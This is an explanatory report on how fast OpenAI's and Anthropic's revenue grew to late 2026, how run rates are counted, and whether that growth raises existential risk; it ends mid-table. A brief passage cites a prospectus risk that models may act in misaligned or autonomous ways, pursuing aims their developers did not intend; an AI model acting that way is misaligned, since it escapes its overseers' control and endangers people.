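# The growth of AI revenue and its effect on existential risk

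## What AI revenue is, and the argument that its growth raises existential risk

AI revenue is the money companies earn by selling the use of artificial intelligence models. Most of it appears to go to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models. Google is one too, but its AI revenue is harder to single out because it sells its models inside a much larger business.

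The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has at least tripled every year since the start of 2024. One worry is that this revenue pays for computers and researchers, which bring stronger models sooner and leave less time to make them safe. Another is that if customers pay this much for AI, it may already be close to transforming the economy, with whatever dangers that brings.

### What frontier developers sell

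The most familiar product is the subscription, a fixed monthly fee for using a chatbot or coding tool. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Businesses often buy metered access instead. Their software sends text to the model, and the developer charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Metered revenue can grow tenfold without a new customer if existing customers use more, and it can shrink as easily. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

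Advertising is a newer and still small source of revenue. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that its ad revenue was heading for $1 billion a year, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

Some customers reach the models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps a cut. In an example from *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), a customer pays $100 this way. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. In autumn 2026, the choice of method accounted for the gap between two published figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue, $70 billion and $50 billion.

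An AI developer needs computing power, or compute, to serve customers, train new models and run research experiments. Running a trained model is called inference, whether the request comes from a paying customer or the developer's own researchers. A developer that rents more computers can use them to serve more customers, to train models and run experiments, or to do some of both.

### Run rate and growth factor

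Fast-growing companies often report their run rate, or annualized revenue. This is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. The growth factor is revenue divided by its value a year earlier.

If a company earns $1 billion in January and $3 billion the following January, its run rate has grown from $12 billion to $36 billion, a growth factor of 3, written 3x (the same as 200% growth). But if its sales grew by a constant percentage each month, it booked only about $21 billion in the first calendar year. The faster a company grows, the wider the gap between its run rate and the revenue it booked over the past year. Growth over a few months also has to be converted to an annual rate before it can be compared with a yearly figure. A company that doubles in four months is growing at 8x a year, if it keeps up that pace.

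Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, which makes 364 days, and adding a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, Ehsan (2026) compared the result with the accounts. The run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while revenue booked in the September quarter, multiplied by four, was about $68 billion. The figures differ because they cover different weeks and revenue was rising. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is not a forecast and that nobody outside the company has verified it.

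### What revenue does not measure

News reports on the AI boom switch freely between developers' revenue, chip makers' revenue, profits, valuations and effects on GDP, but anyone making an argument about revenue has to distinguish between them.

A chip maker such as Nvidia earns revenue when it sells processors, which may be long before any customer pays to use a model that runs on them. Part of what customers later pay OpenAI or Anthropic goes to chip makers through cloud providers, so adding developers' revenue to chip makers' revenue counts some dollars twice. Chip makers also supply many users besides the frontier developers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Some chip makers also invest in developers.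 Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the investors who put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private placement alongside its stock-market listing in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Profit is revenue minus costs, so it can be negative even when revenue is growing quickly. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means its revenue covered a little under half of its operating costs. Net losses can also be misleading. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 included a charge of $72.4 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch explain that this charge arose largely because Anthropic owed investors debt that converts into shares, and the price of that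 debt rose with the share price as the company became more valuable.

A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, based on the profits they expect years from now. Anthropic's was about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The valuation therefore fell about 13% between the open and the close, with no known change in the company's sales.

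Finally, GDP counts the value of everything an economy produces, minus what businesses buy from one another to produce it, such as the AI services a law firm buys from Anthropic. AI may add far more to GDP than developers earn if users gain much more than they pay, or less if it only replaces another service that did the job equally well. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Economic impact is different from revenue and can't be calculated from a developer's accounts.

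### Capability, speed and catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second category includes cases in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A disaster that kills a billion people but leaves the rest able to rebuild does not meet the definition. Anthropic's filing for investors includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. The first risk factor listed is that its models may behave "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", where misaligned means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend.

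People who discuss existential risk from AI often confuse the level of AI capability, the rate at which it rises, and the probability of catastrophe. Suppose AI systems learn to run a research laboratory without human help in 2029 in one possible future and in 2037 in another. Both futures reach the same level of capability, but the first reaches it much faster. Whether the probability of catastrophe also differs depends on what people would do with the extra eight years, and in particular on whether they would learn to control such systems.

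Any estimate of the probability should also state the period it covers. Faster progress could raise the chance of a catastrophe before 2035 merely by bringing forward a danger that would have arrived anyway. The more serious claim is that faster progress raises the chance of a catastrophe ever happening.

### Revenue as a cause

With these terms in place, the causal argument has four premises:

1. The revenue of frontier developers will keep multiplying from year to year.
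2. Growing revenue raises what developers spend on compute and research.
3. More spending makes AI capabilities advance faster than they otherwise would.
4. Faster advance raises the probability of an existential catastrophe.

If all four hold, continued revenue growth makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

The first premise is a forecast, and the others describe what follows if revenue grows. Someone who expects sales to level off next year can still accept premises 2 to 4, and would then see the levelling-off as good for safety. Anyone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth will see revenue growth as a way to get the benefits of AI sooner.

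Premises 2 to 4, as worded, can also be true whether the effects they describe are large or small, so the argument can be sound even if the overall effect is tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more revenue leads to 0.8% more spending, that 1% more spending makes progress 0.5% faster, and that 1% faster progress multiplies the probability of catastrophe by 1.002, a rise of 0.2%. Then 1% more revenue would raise the probability by about 0.08% of its current value (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08). Doubling revenue would multiply the probability by 2 to the power 0.08, or about 1.06, so a risk of 10% would become 10.6%. If a 1% increase at each step instead caused a 1% increase at the next, doubling revenue would raise the risk from 10% to 20%.

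People close to the industry have made parts of this argument. *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI article (You and Bye, 2026), describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute makes better AI. This loop covers premises 2 and 3. It also complicates the argument, because if better models sell better, the growth in premise 1 depends partly on the progress in premise 3.

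A statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports premise 4. In a September 2026 essay, quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He made this conditional on people using the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. "Seriously wrong" is also a looser standard than existential catastrophe. Still, the head of one of the two companies whose sales are at issue thinks the pace of progress affects the danger.

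### Revenue as a sign

The argument from evidence starts from the premise that customers pay for AI because it does useful work for them. Large and fast-growing revenue therefore shows that AI does a large and fast-growing amount of useful work. This suggests that transformative AI is near, where "transformative" means changing the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The argument doesn't depend on how developers use the revenue, and would hold even if they gave all of it to their shareholders. Because its conclusion is about timing, it needs a further premise about how dangerous transformative AI would be before it can support a conclusion about catastrophe.

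The two arguments differ on what would happen if a government taxed AI subscriptions and usage so heavily that half the customers left. According to the causal argument, spending would fall, progress would slow and the world would become somewhat safer. According to the argument from evidence, the tax would only make revenue a worse measure of AI capabilities, because revenue would halve while the models' capabilities stayed the same.

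The two claims are easy to confuse because revenue and capability would rise together if either were true. More capable models would sell better even if sales paid for none of the research, so a chart showing both rising cannot by itself establish premises 2 and 3. Writers often reasonably make both claims at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives two reasons for collecting company data, one about what causes progress, that developers improve their technology by scaling up compute and labour, and one about how to observe it, that revenue and usage track the effect AI already has on the world.

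AI can also advance without revenue either causing or indicating its progress. For example, a state could set up a laboratory with the same budget as a leading developer. The laboratory would buy the same chips, hire equally good researchers and train equally capable models, but sell nothing. Revenue would cause none of its progress, because the treasury would pay for everything, and an analyst who watched only sales figures would learn nothing about what the laboratory had built. Yet its models would advance as fast as the commercial developer's and might pose the same risk.

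In that case premises 3 and 4 still apply, with taxes in place of sales. Revenue therefore matters as a cause only to the extent that developers could not have raised the money elsewhere. Real companies fall between the state laboratory and a firm funded by its sales. OpenAI, for example, has a quarterly loss larger than its revenue and already relies heavily on investors.

### Why the question is live

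In August 2026, You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion. That is a little under one-thousandth of the $118 trillion world economy (a World Bank figure cited by Mint). Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold in two years and about a thousandfold in six. So, You and Bye write, either growth slows within about six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the whole economy.

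They call the extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They also leave open how revenue on that scale would relate to GDP, and say only that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world. Ehsan notes that Anthropic told investors in its filing to expect its run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. Even if AI did reshape the economy, that would not in itself be a catastrophe, so premise 4 would still be open to dispute. But six years is a short time, and each further year of tripling would leave one year fewer.

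## How fast AI revenue has grown since 2023

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $210 million a year. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of that year was $41 million. By late autumn 2026, the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $131 billion a year. Growth was fastest in the first half of 2026 and has slowed since, though the size of the slowdown depends on which figures one uses.

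### The record

Epoch AI collected the figures up to early 2025 from press reports, which drew on leaked documents and remarks by executives. It allows for an error of about 30% either way in each figure. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are more reliable, because a company has to publish accounts before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and outsiders know its quarterly revenue only from people who have seen what it tells investors.

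You and Bye combine OpenAI and Anthropic because Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it, so Anthropic's growth alone would exaggerate the market's growth. The table uses their combined run rates up to August 2026. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from Asianet Newsable (2026), and Anthropic's comes from its filing, which Ehsan reported. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is its half-year revenue, $16.29 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), minus its second-quarter revenue.

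| Measure and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Combined growth, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, start of 2023 | $0.2B | – | – | – |
| Run rate, October 2023 | $1.3B | $0.1B | $1.4B | – |
| Run rate, start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1B | – |
| Run rate, start of 2025 | – | $1B | $6.5B | 3.1x |
| Run rate, start of 2026 | $20B | $9B | $30B | 4.7x |
| Run rate, August 2026 | $40B | $65B | $105B | 7.5x |
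| Run rate, end of September 2026 | $50B | $71B | $121B | – |
| Run rate, end of October 2026 | – | $81B | – | – |
| Run rate, end of November 2026 | $50B | – | – | – |
| Revenue, January to March 2026 | $5.7B | $4.7B | $10.4B | – |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $6.7B | $11.6B | $18.3B | 9.4x |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10B | $17B | $27B | 4.8x |

The $131 billion is Anthropic's figure for October plus OpenAI's for November. It is about 62 times the combined run rate at the start of 2024, or growth of a little over 4x a year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 2x a year, according to You and Bye.

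Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Over a full year, the third-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 (1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47), and the second-quarter rate by about 35. A year at the second-quarter rate would have raised Anthropic's quarterly revenue from $11.6 billion to about $400 billion, so some slowdown was certain. OpenAI's growth sped up, from 18% in the second quarter (about 1.9x a year) to nearly 50% in the third (about 5x a year).

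### Gross and net sales

People were confused about OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 because Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers before the provider takes its cut, while OpenAI counts them after.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's revenue run rate was close to $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that documents shared with investors put the run rate at about $50 billion (summarized in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*). A person familiar with the matter then gave Reuters the same figure (Business Standard, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026).

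Accounts differ on where the higher number came from. Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) repeats the Financial Times account, in which investors scaled up OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's and got the $40 billion that the press reported in August. OpenAI later told investors that it had grown by more than 70%, and $40 billion plus 70% is $68 billion. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI itself had told investors at an event that it was approaching $70 billion. OpenAI did not lose any sales in either account.

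The correction also affects the combined total of $105 billion for August. If the Financial Times account is right, the $40 billion that You and Bye used for OpenAI was already a gross figure, and OpenAI's net run rate at the start of July would have been about $29 billion ($50 billion divided by 1.7). Replacing the $40 billion with $30 billion lowers the combined total to $95 billion. It also lowers growth in 2026 up to August from 7.5x a year to about 6.4x, which is still faster than in 2025.

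Anthropic's revenue can also be counted net, by subtracting the share its cloud partners keep. They keep about 16% of sales made through them, according to a Reuters analysis, and those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The partners therefore keep about 8% of all Anthropic's revenue, which reduces its $71 billion at the end of September to about $65 billion. OpenAI's revenue that month was almost level with Anthropic's if both are counted gross, but about a quarter smaller if both are counted net.

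The choice of method matters much less for growth, as long as a company keeps using the same one and the share of its sales made through partners stays about the same. Anthropic's share was 47% in 2025 and almost the same in 2026, so its growth factor would be nearly identical under either method.

### One month multiplied by twelve

Anthropic's run rate grew by 25% between the end of July and the end of October, from about $65 billion to $81 billion, which is equivalent to 2.4x a year. The run rate was $71 billion at the end of September (by Ehsan's calculation), so it grew at an annualized rate of 1.7x in August and September and 4.8x in October. Rates measured over a month or two can therefore be misleading about whether growth is slowing or speeding up.

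Some of this movement may have little to do with demand. Ehsan notes that the run rate can shift with holidays and can include money from customers Anthropic later finds broke its rules. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that usage falls seasonally in the third quarter.

Booked revenue is steadier, but it is slow to reflect changes in the growth rate. Anthropic's 47% rise in the third quarter compares average revenue from July to September with the average from April to June, when sales were climbing steeply. Fortune (2026) put the run rate at $47 billion in May. By the end of July, the run rate was already about 40% above the second-quarter average, so most of the third quarter's growth had happened before August.

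The same delay will make OpenAI's fourth-quarter growth look faster than it is. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its annualized run rate had reached $50 billion by the end of the quarter. If the run rate stays there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will still rise 25%, to about $12.5 billion.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In August, You and Bye saw a hint that growth was slowing. The combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warned against reading much into this because the dates and amounts were too uncertain.

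On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with a revenue run rate of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. The article also ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its sources are anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The figure for two months earlier is better supported, because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that the company had finished the third quarter close to $50 billion.

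The Journal's sources mostly blame a disappointing new model. Sales surged after OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, but its successor, GPT-6.2, was less well received. If that is the whole explanation, some of the missing growth probably went to Anthropic, whose run rate rose by $10 billion in October. Assuming OpenAI was at $50 billion in October too, the combined run rate grew by about 8% that month, or 2.6x a year. This estimate covers only one month and has all the weaknesses just described, but it is well below any yearly factor in the table.

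Demand may instead have weakened for both companies, and Anthropic's November sales would help show which explanation is right. Before OpenAI's stall, Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. To get there from $81 billion at the end of October, it would have to grow 23% in two months, a rate of about 3.5x a year.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate" as the market matures. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) quotes the passage. The warning is weak evidence on its own, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. But Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen by two-thirds by the time it filed.

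### What drove the growth

Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The most important product has been the coding agent, a program in which a model writes code, runs it and fixes its own mistakes with little supervision. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in the first quarter of 2025. The company's quarterly revenue grew from $376 million in that quarter to 30 times as much five quarters later.

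You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, which took OpenAI from tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, before its growth slowed to 3x in 2024. Much of OpenAI's surge in the third quarter of 2026 also came from businesses. Mills reports that its sales to them more than doubled between July and late September.

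Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from customers it already had. In September 2026, customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they had then, even after accounting for those who cut back or left (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)). Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over that year. If the ninefold figure covers all customers, those from 2025 supplied about three-quarters of revenue in 2026. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and many of these were probably existing customers whose bills had grown.

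The reason they spent more is less clear. You and Bye distinguish progress, where better models can do new kinds of work, from diffusion, where more people start using what models can already do. Diffusion slows after a few years as new users run out, while progress can keep adding revenue as long as models keep improving.

Some evidence points to progress as a cause of the growth. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. OpenAI's sales also rose after a popular release and stalled after an unpopular one. But customers tend to switch to the newest model, and many would otherwise have kept paying for the old one, so the 80% doesn't show how much revenue the new models added. A popular release can also take business from a rival without enlarging the market. A bank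 whose bill has grown ninefold may be giving Claude harder work, or may have given it to nine times as many employees. You and Bye think progress and diffusion were both important but do not estimate how much each contributed.

Revenue grew while prices fell. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. It also cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. After a fivefold cut, a company has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, so usage must have grown much faster than revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace.

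That condition may have failed for OpenAI in the autumn. A strongly bearish post on the website Freedom Bunker cites figures from Ramp, a business payments company, in which the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by about 45% after mid-September and usage fell too. The figures cover only Ramp's customers and the post reads them off a chart, so they are at most a reason to look for better data. Weaker demand could explain both declines, but so could customers leaving for Anthropic.

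Cheap rivals have so far taken a larger share of usage than of spending. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customer spending on the platform.

There seems to be no public figure for how much of this revenue comes from customers who themselves depend on investors' money. The share matters because start-ups would cut their spending on AI just when investors were also becoming less willing to fund the developers. Established companies seem to be very important customers for Anthropic. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay it at least $100,000 a year. Meta and Microsoft have spent billions of dollars on its models, but both have recently been steering their staff towards tools built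 in-house, which suggests that large customers can also cut back even when they have plenty of money.

### The wider market

OpenAI and Anthropic take in roughly half of the money spent on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The research group Exponential View estimated the whole market at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and close to $200 billion in August (cited in You and Bye). The June estimate counts each dollar once, even if it passes through several companies. None of the other companies that mainly develop models, such as Mistral in France or the Chinese laboratories, had reached a run rate of $1 billion a year at last report.

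The rest presumably goes to Google, cloud providers and companies that build products on other firms' models. In January 2025 Microsoft alone was reportedly earning $13 billion a year from AI, about twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Part of Microsoft's AI revenue came from reselling OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have grown faster than the overall market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's revenue estimates also leave out what AI earns inside a company's other products, such as the summaries in Google Search. Those uses might be worth much more to Google than the models it sells directly.

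## The growth rates that forecasts assume

Anyone who forecasts AI revenue has to decide what will happen to the growth factor. It could stay the same, fall as the companies get larger, or fall and then recover when AI learns to do a new kind of work. The choice has a very large effect on a four-year forecast, though it makes little difference over a few months.

### A constant growth factor

The simplest forecast multiplies revenue by the same number every year:

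R(t) = R₀ × g^t

Here R₀ is revenue today, g is the growth factor and t is the number of years from now. This growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis represent equal multiplications.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's revenue grew at 13.8x a year from March to December 2023 (90% interval 9.5x to 20x), and at 3.2x a year from then until August 2025 (3.0x to 3.4x). Epoch compared one straight line through OpenAI's run rates with two lines joined at a bend. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The two lines still scored better, with the bend at the end of 2023.

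Extending the second line from $13 billion in August 2025 gives about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, almost exactly what OpenAI reached. The match was partly luck, because the line was too high both earlier and later. At the start of July, the line was at $38 billion, while OpenAI's run rate was probably about $29 billion. By the end of November, the line was at $61 billion and the run rate was still $50 billion.

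In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue had grown since each company first reported a run rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's had grown 3.4x a year and Anthropic's 10x. A constant growth rate fit each company's record closely, but a model in which growth slowed to 7x a year in July 2025 fit Anthropic's somewhat better. Epoch called this weak evidence of a slowdown.

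Anthropic's growth then sped up. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion by the end of October. Growth of 10x a year would have taken it to $61 billion by then, and growth of 7x a year, which had fitted the earlier data better, to $46 billion.

Epoch AI doesn't expect constant growth to last, and in a shorter version of the comparison it called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". The assumption can be tested in late May 2027. If the two companies' combined run rate triples over the year from late November 2026, it will pass about $227 billion by then. Even allowing for a 30% error in the reported figures, a reported run rate below $160 billion would be hard to reconcile with tripling.

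### The absurd totals

Exponential growth always reaches an impossible number if extended far enough. A sceptic in an online debate about AI timelines made this point with Anthropic's run rate, which rose 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Three more years at that pace would take it to $9 trillion, and another three to $2.7 quadrillion, about 23 times the size of the present world economy.

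The sceptic also argues that past revenue doesn't show what caused the growth or whether that cause will persist. A sandwich chain growing at 15% a year would also overtake the American economy in a few decades if its growth continued, but that is no reason to expect it to. On this view, anyone who predicts that AI will earn trillions of dollars has to argue from what the technology can do rather than from the extrapolation.

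Defenders of extrapolation reply that a trend can be useful for near-term forecasts even if it will eventually break. The sceptic's own example supports them. A 300-fold rise in three years is 6.7x a year, and growth at that pace from $30 billion at the end of March 2026 leads to $91 billion at the end of October. Anthropic's figure was $81 billion, only 11% lower, so the trend was useful for forecasting 2026 even though it gives an impossible figure for 2032.

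They also point out that AI would be transforming the economy long before its revenue reached quadrillions. At 3x a year, the two companies' combined revenue would pass $10 trillion in about four years, so the trend would only have to last that long. This answers the objection that the extrapolation is absurd, but it doesn't meet sceptics' main demand, which is to explain what would make revenue triple each year for four years.

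For a trend with an unknown cause, some people use a rule of thumb called the Lindy effect, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. The rule assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, so we are as likely to be in the first half as the second. The chance that the trend lasts at least k times as long again is then 1/(1 + k). Under this rule, after three years of rapid growth, the chance of at least three more years is one in two, and the chance of at least six more is one in three.

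But people started watching AI revenue because it was growing unusually fast, perhaps near its peak rate, so they didn't start at a random moment. The rule also ignores limits such as the size of the economy. It is little more than a reason not to assume that growth is about to stop.

### A growth factor that falls with size

Most companies grow more slowly as they get larger. A forecast can allow for this by giving each year its own growth factor:

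R(t + 1) = R(t) × g(t), with g(t) falling over time

How much growth slows can also depend on the size of revenue. Suppose the growth rate, which is the growth factor minus 1, shrinks by a fraction d every time revenue doubles. After n doublings, a growth rate of r₀ becomes r₀ × (1 − d)^n. If revenue triples in the first year and d is one-third, the yearly growth factors are roughly 3x, 2.1x, 1.7x and 1.5x. If d is one-half, revenue rises by the same number of dollars each year, and the factors are roughly 3x, 1.7x, 1.4x and 1.3x.

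You and Bye say it would be natural to expect a similar sequence for frontier AI, with revenue growing 3x a year, then 2x, then 1.5x, and eventually the 1.2x to 1.3x of today's large technology companies. They give the usual reasons: developers run out of easy technical improvements, products mature and most potential customers have already signed up. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, OpenAI also projected slowing growth in the third quarter of 2025, with revenue growing 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028. That would take its annual revenue from $13 billion to just under $100 billion.

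There are some signs that Anthropic is running out of large customers to sign up. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Signing up all the others would only about triple the number of such companies. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that customers spending over $100,000 a year supplied 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of any future growth will therefore have to come from existing customers spending more, or from new kinds of customer.

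There is stronger historical support for assuming that growth will slow. Epoch searched the past fifty years for American companies that had grown as fast as OpenAI, leaving out growth that came mainly from mergers. It found four that went from less than $1 billion in annual revenue to more than $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google later reached $100 billion. Its revenue was doubling every year when it first passed $10 billion, but took about ten years to grow tenfold again, an average of less than 1.3x a year.

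Seven American companies have grown from roughly $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within about a decade. Their median growth factor during that growth was 1.3x a year. Tesla and Meta were the fastest of these companies, taking seven years each. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five years.

Epoch also looked for companies with revenue above $10 billion that had more than doubled it in a single year. It found only three:

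- Nvidia did it twice, starting from about $28 billion.
- Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014, thanks to a new hepatitis C drug.
- Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022, when natural gas prices spiked.

Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and then declined over the next two years. Epoch relied largely on AI models to find these cases and checked only some of them by hand, so it may have missed others.

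OpenAI and Anthropic are already exceptions to this history. Their combined run rate grew from $10 billion to about $100 billion in roughly a year and a half. A run rate passes each milestone before annual revenue does, and combining two companies also makes milestones easier to reach, but Anthropic is an exception even by itself and on booked revenue. It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint. That is about seven times its revenue for all of 2025, which was roughly $4.6 billion as implied by its reported growth rates.

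The combined growth factor rose from 3.1x to at least 6.4x between 2024 and August 2026, while revenue multiplied almost fiftyfold, so growth does not always fall with size. The figures for autumn 2026 are much more consistent with growth falling as revenue rises, but they cover only a few months. The historical cases are good evidence that growth will slow at some point, but they are little help in predicting when, because none of those companies was growing this fast at this size.

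### Successive S-curves

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve. They grow slowly in dollar terms at first, then quickly, and level off once most of the people who want the product have it. If AI keeps gaining abilities that each open a new market, total revenue is a sum of S-curves:

R(t) = K₁ / (1 + e^(−a₁(t − t₁))) + K₂ / (1 + e^(−a₂(t − t₂))) + …

In each term, K is the yearly revenue from that market when it is full, a sets how fast the market fills, and t₁ or t₂ is the date when it is half full.

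Slowing growth in total revenue can hide a new market that is growing quickly. Suppose today's products can earn at most $300 billion a year and already earn $131 billion. Next year a new ability brings in its first $5 billion, in a market that can eventually reach $1 trillion a year. Revenue in each market grows 4x a year when it is far below its maximum. Combined revenue then grows 1.8x in the first year, 1.3x in the second, 1.2x in the third and 1.5x in the fourth. After the third year, an analyst looking only at the total would probably conclude that the boom was over.

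You and Bye raise the possibility that the surges set off by ChatGPT and by coding agents were two such curves. The second surge may now be fading as the first did. The bend that Epoch found at the end of 2023 fits this account, and so does the rise in the growth factor during 2026. A model in which the growth factor only falls with size can't explain that rise.

It is hard to know how large each market is, but Epoch made a rough estimate in its article on OpenAI's projections. It assumed that current and near-term AI products make people 10% more productive at all work that can be done remotely, that such work accounts for about 20% of the $110 trillion world economy, and that OpenAI captures 10% of the gain. OpenAI's potential revenue would then be about $220 billion a year ($110 trillion × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is already more than half of that.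 If the estimate is right, growth should slow sharply unless AI opens new markets. But Epoch calls the inputs speculative, and a productivity gain of 20% instead of 10% would double that potential revenue.

The S-curve account is also difficult to refute, because with enough curves of the right sizes it can fit any revenue history after the fact. To make it testable, a forecaster has to name the next important ability in advance. You and Bye suggest two candidates, agents that can carry out large projects and agents that automate office work well beyond programming. If one of these arrived and revenue growth didn't pick up within a year or so, that would count against the account. Several years of steady tripling with no notable new ability would also count against it.

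### How past forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of AI revenue is part of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a fictional leading company called OpenBrain automates AI research. The company's run rate reaches about $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* worked out where the money might come from. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the scenario, started with OpenAI's revenue in early 2025:

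| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8x |
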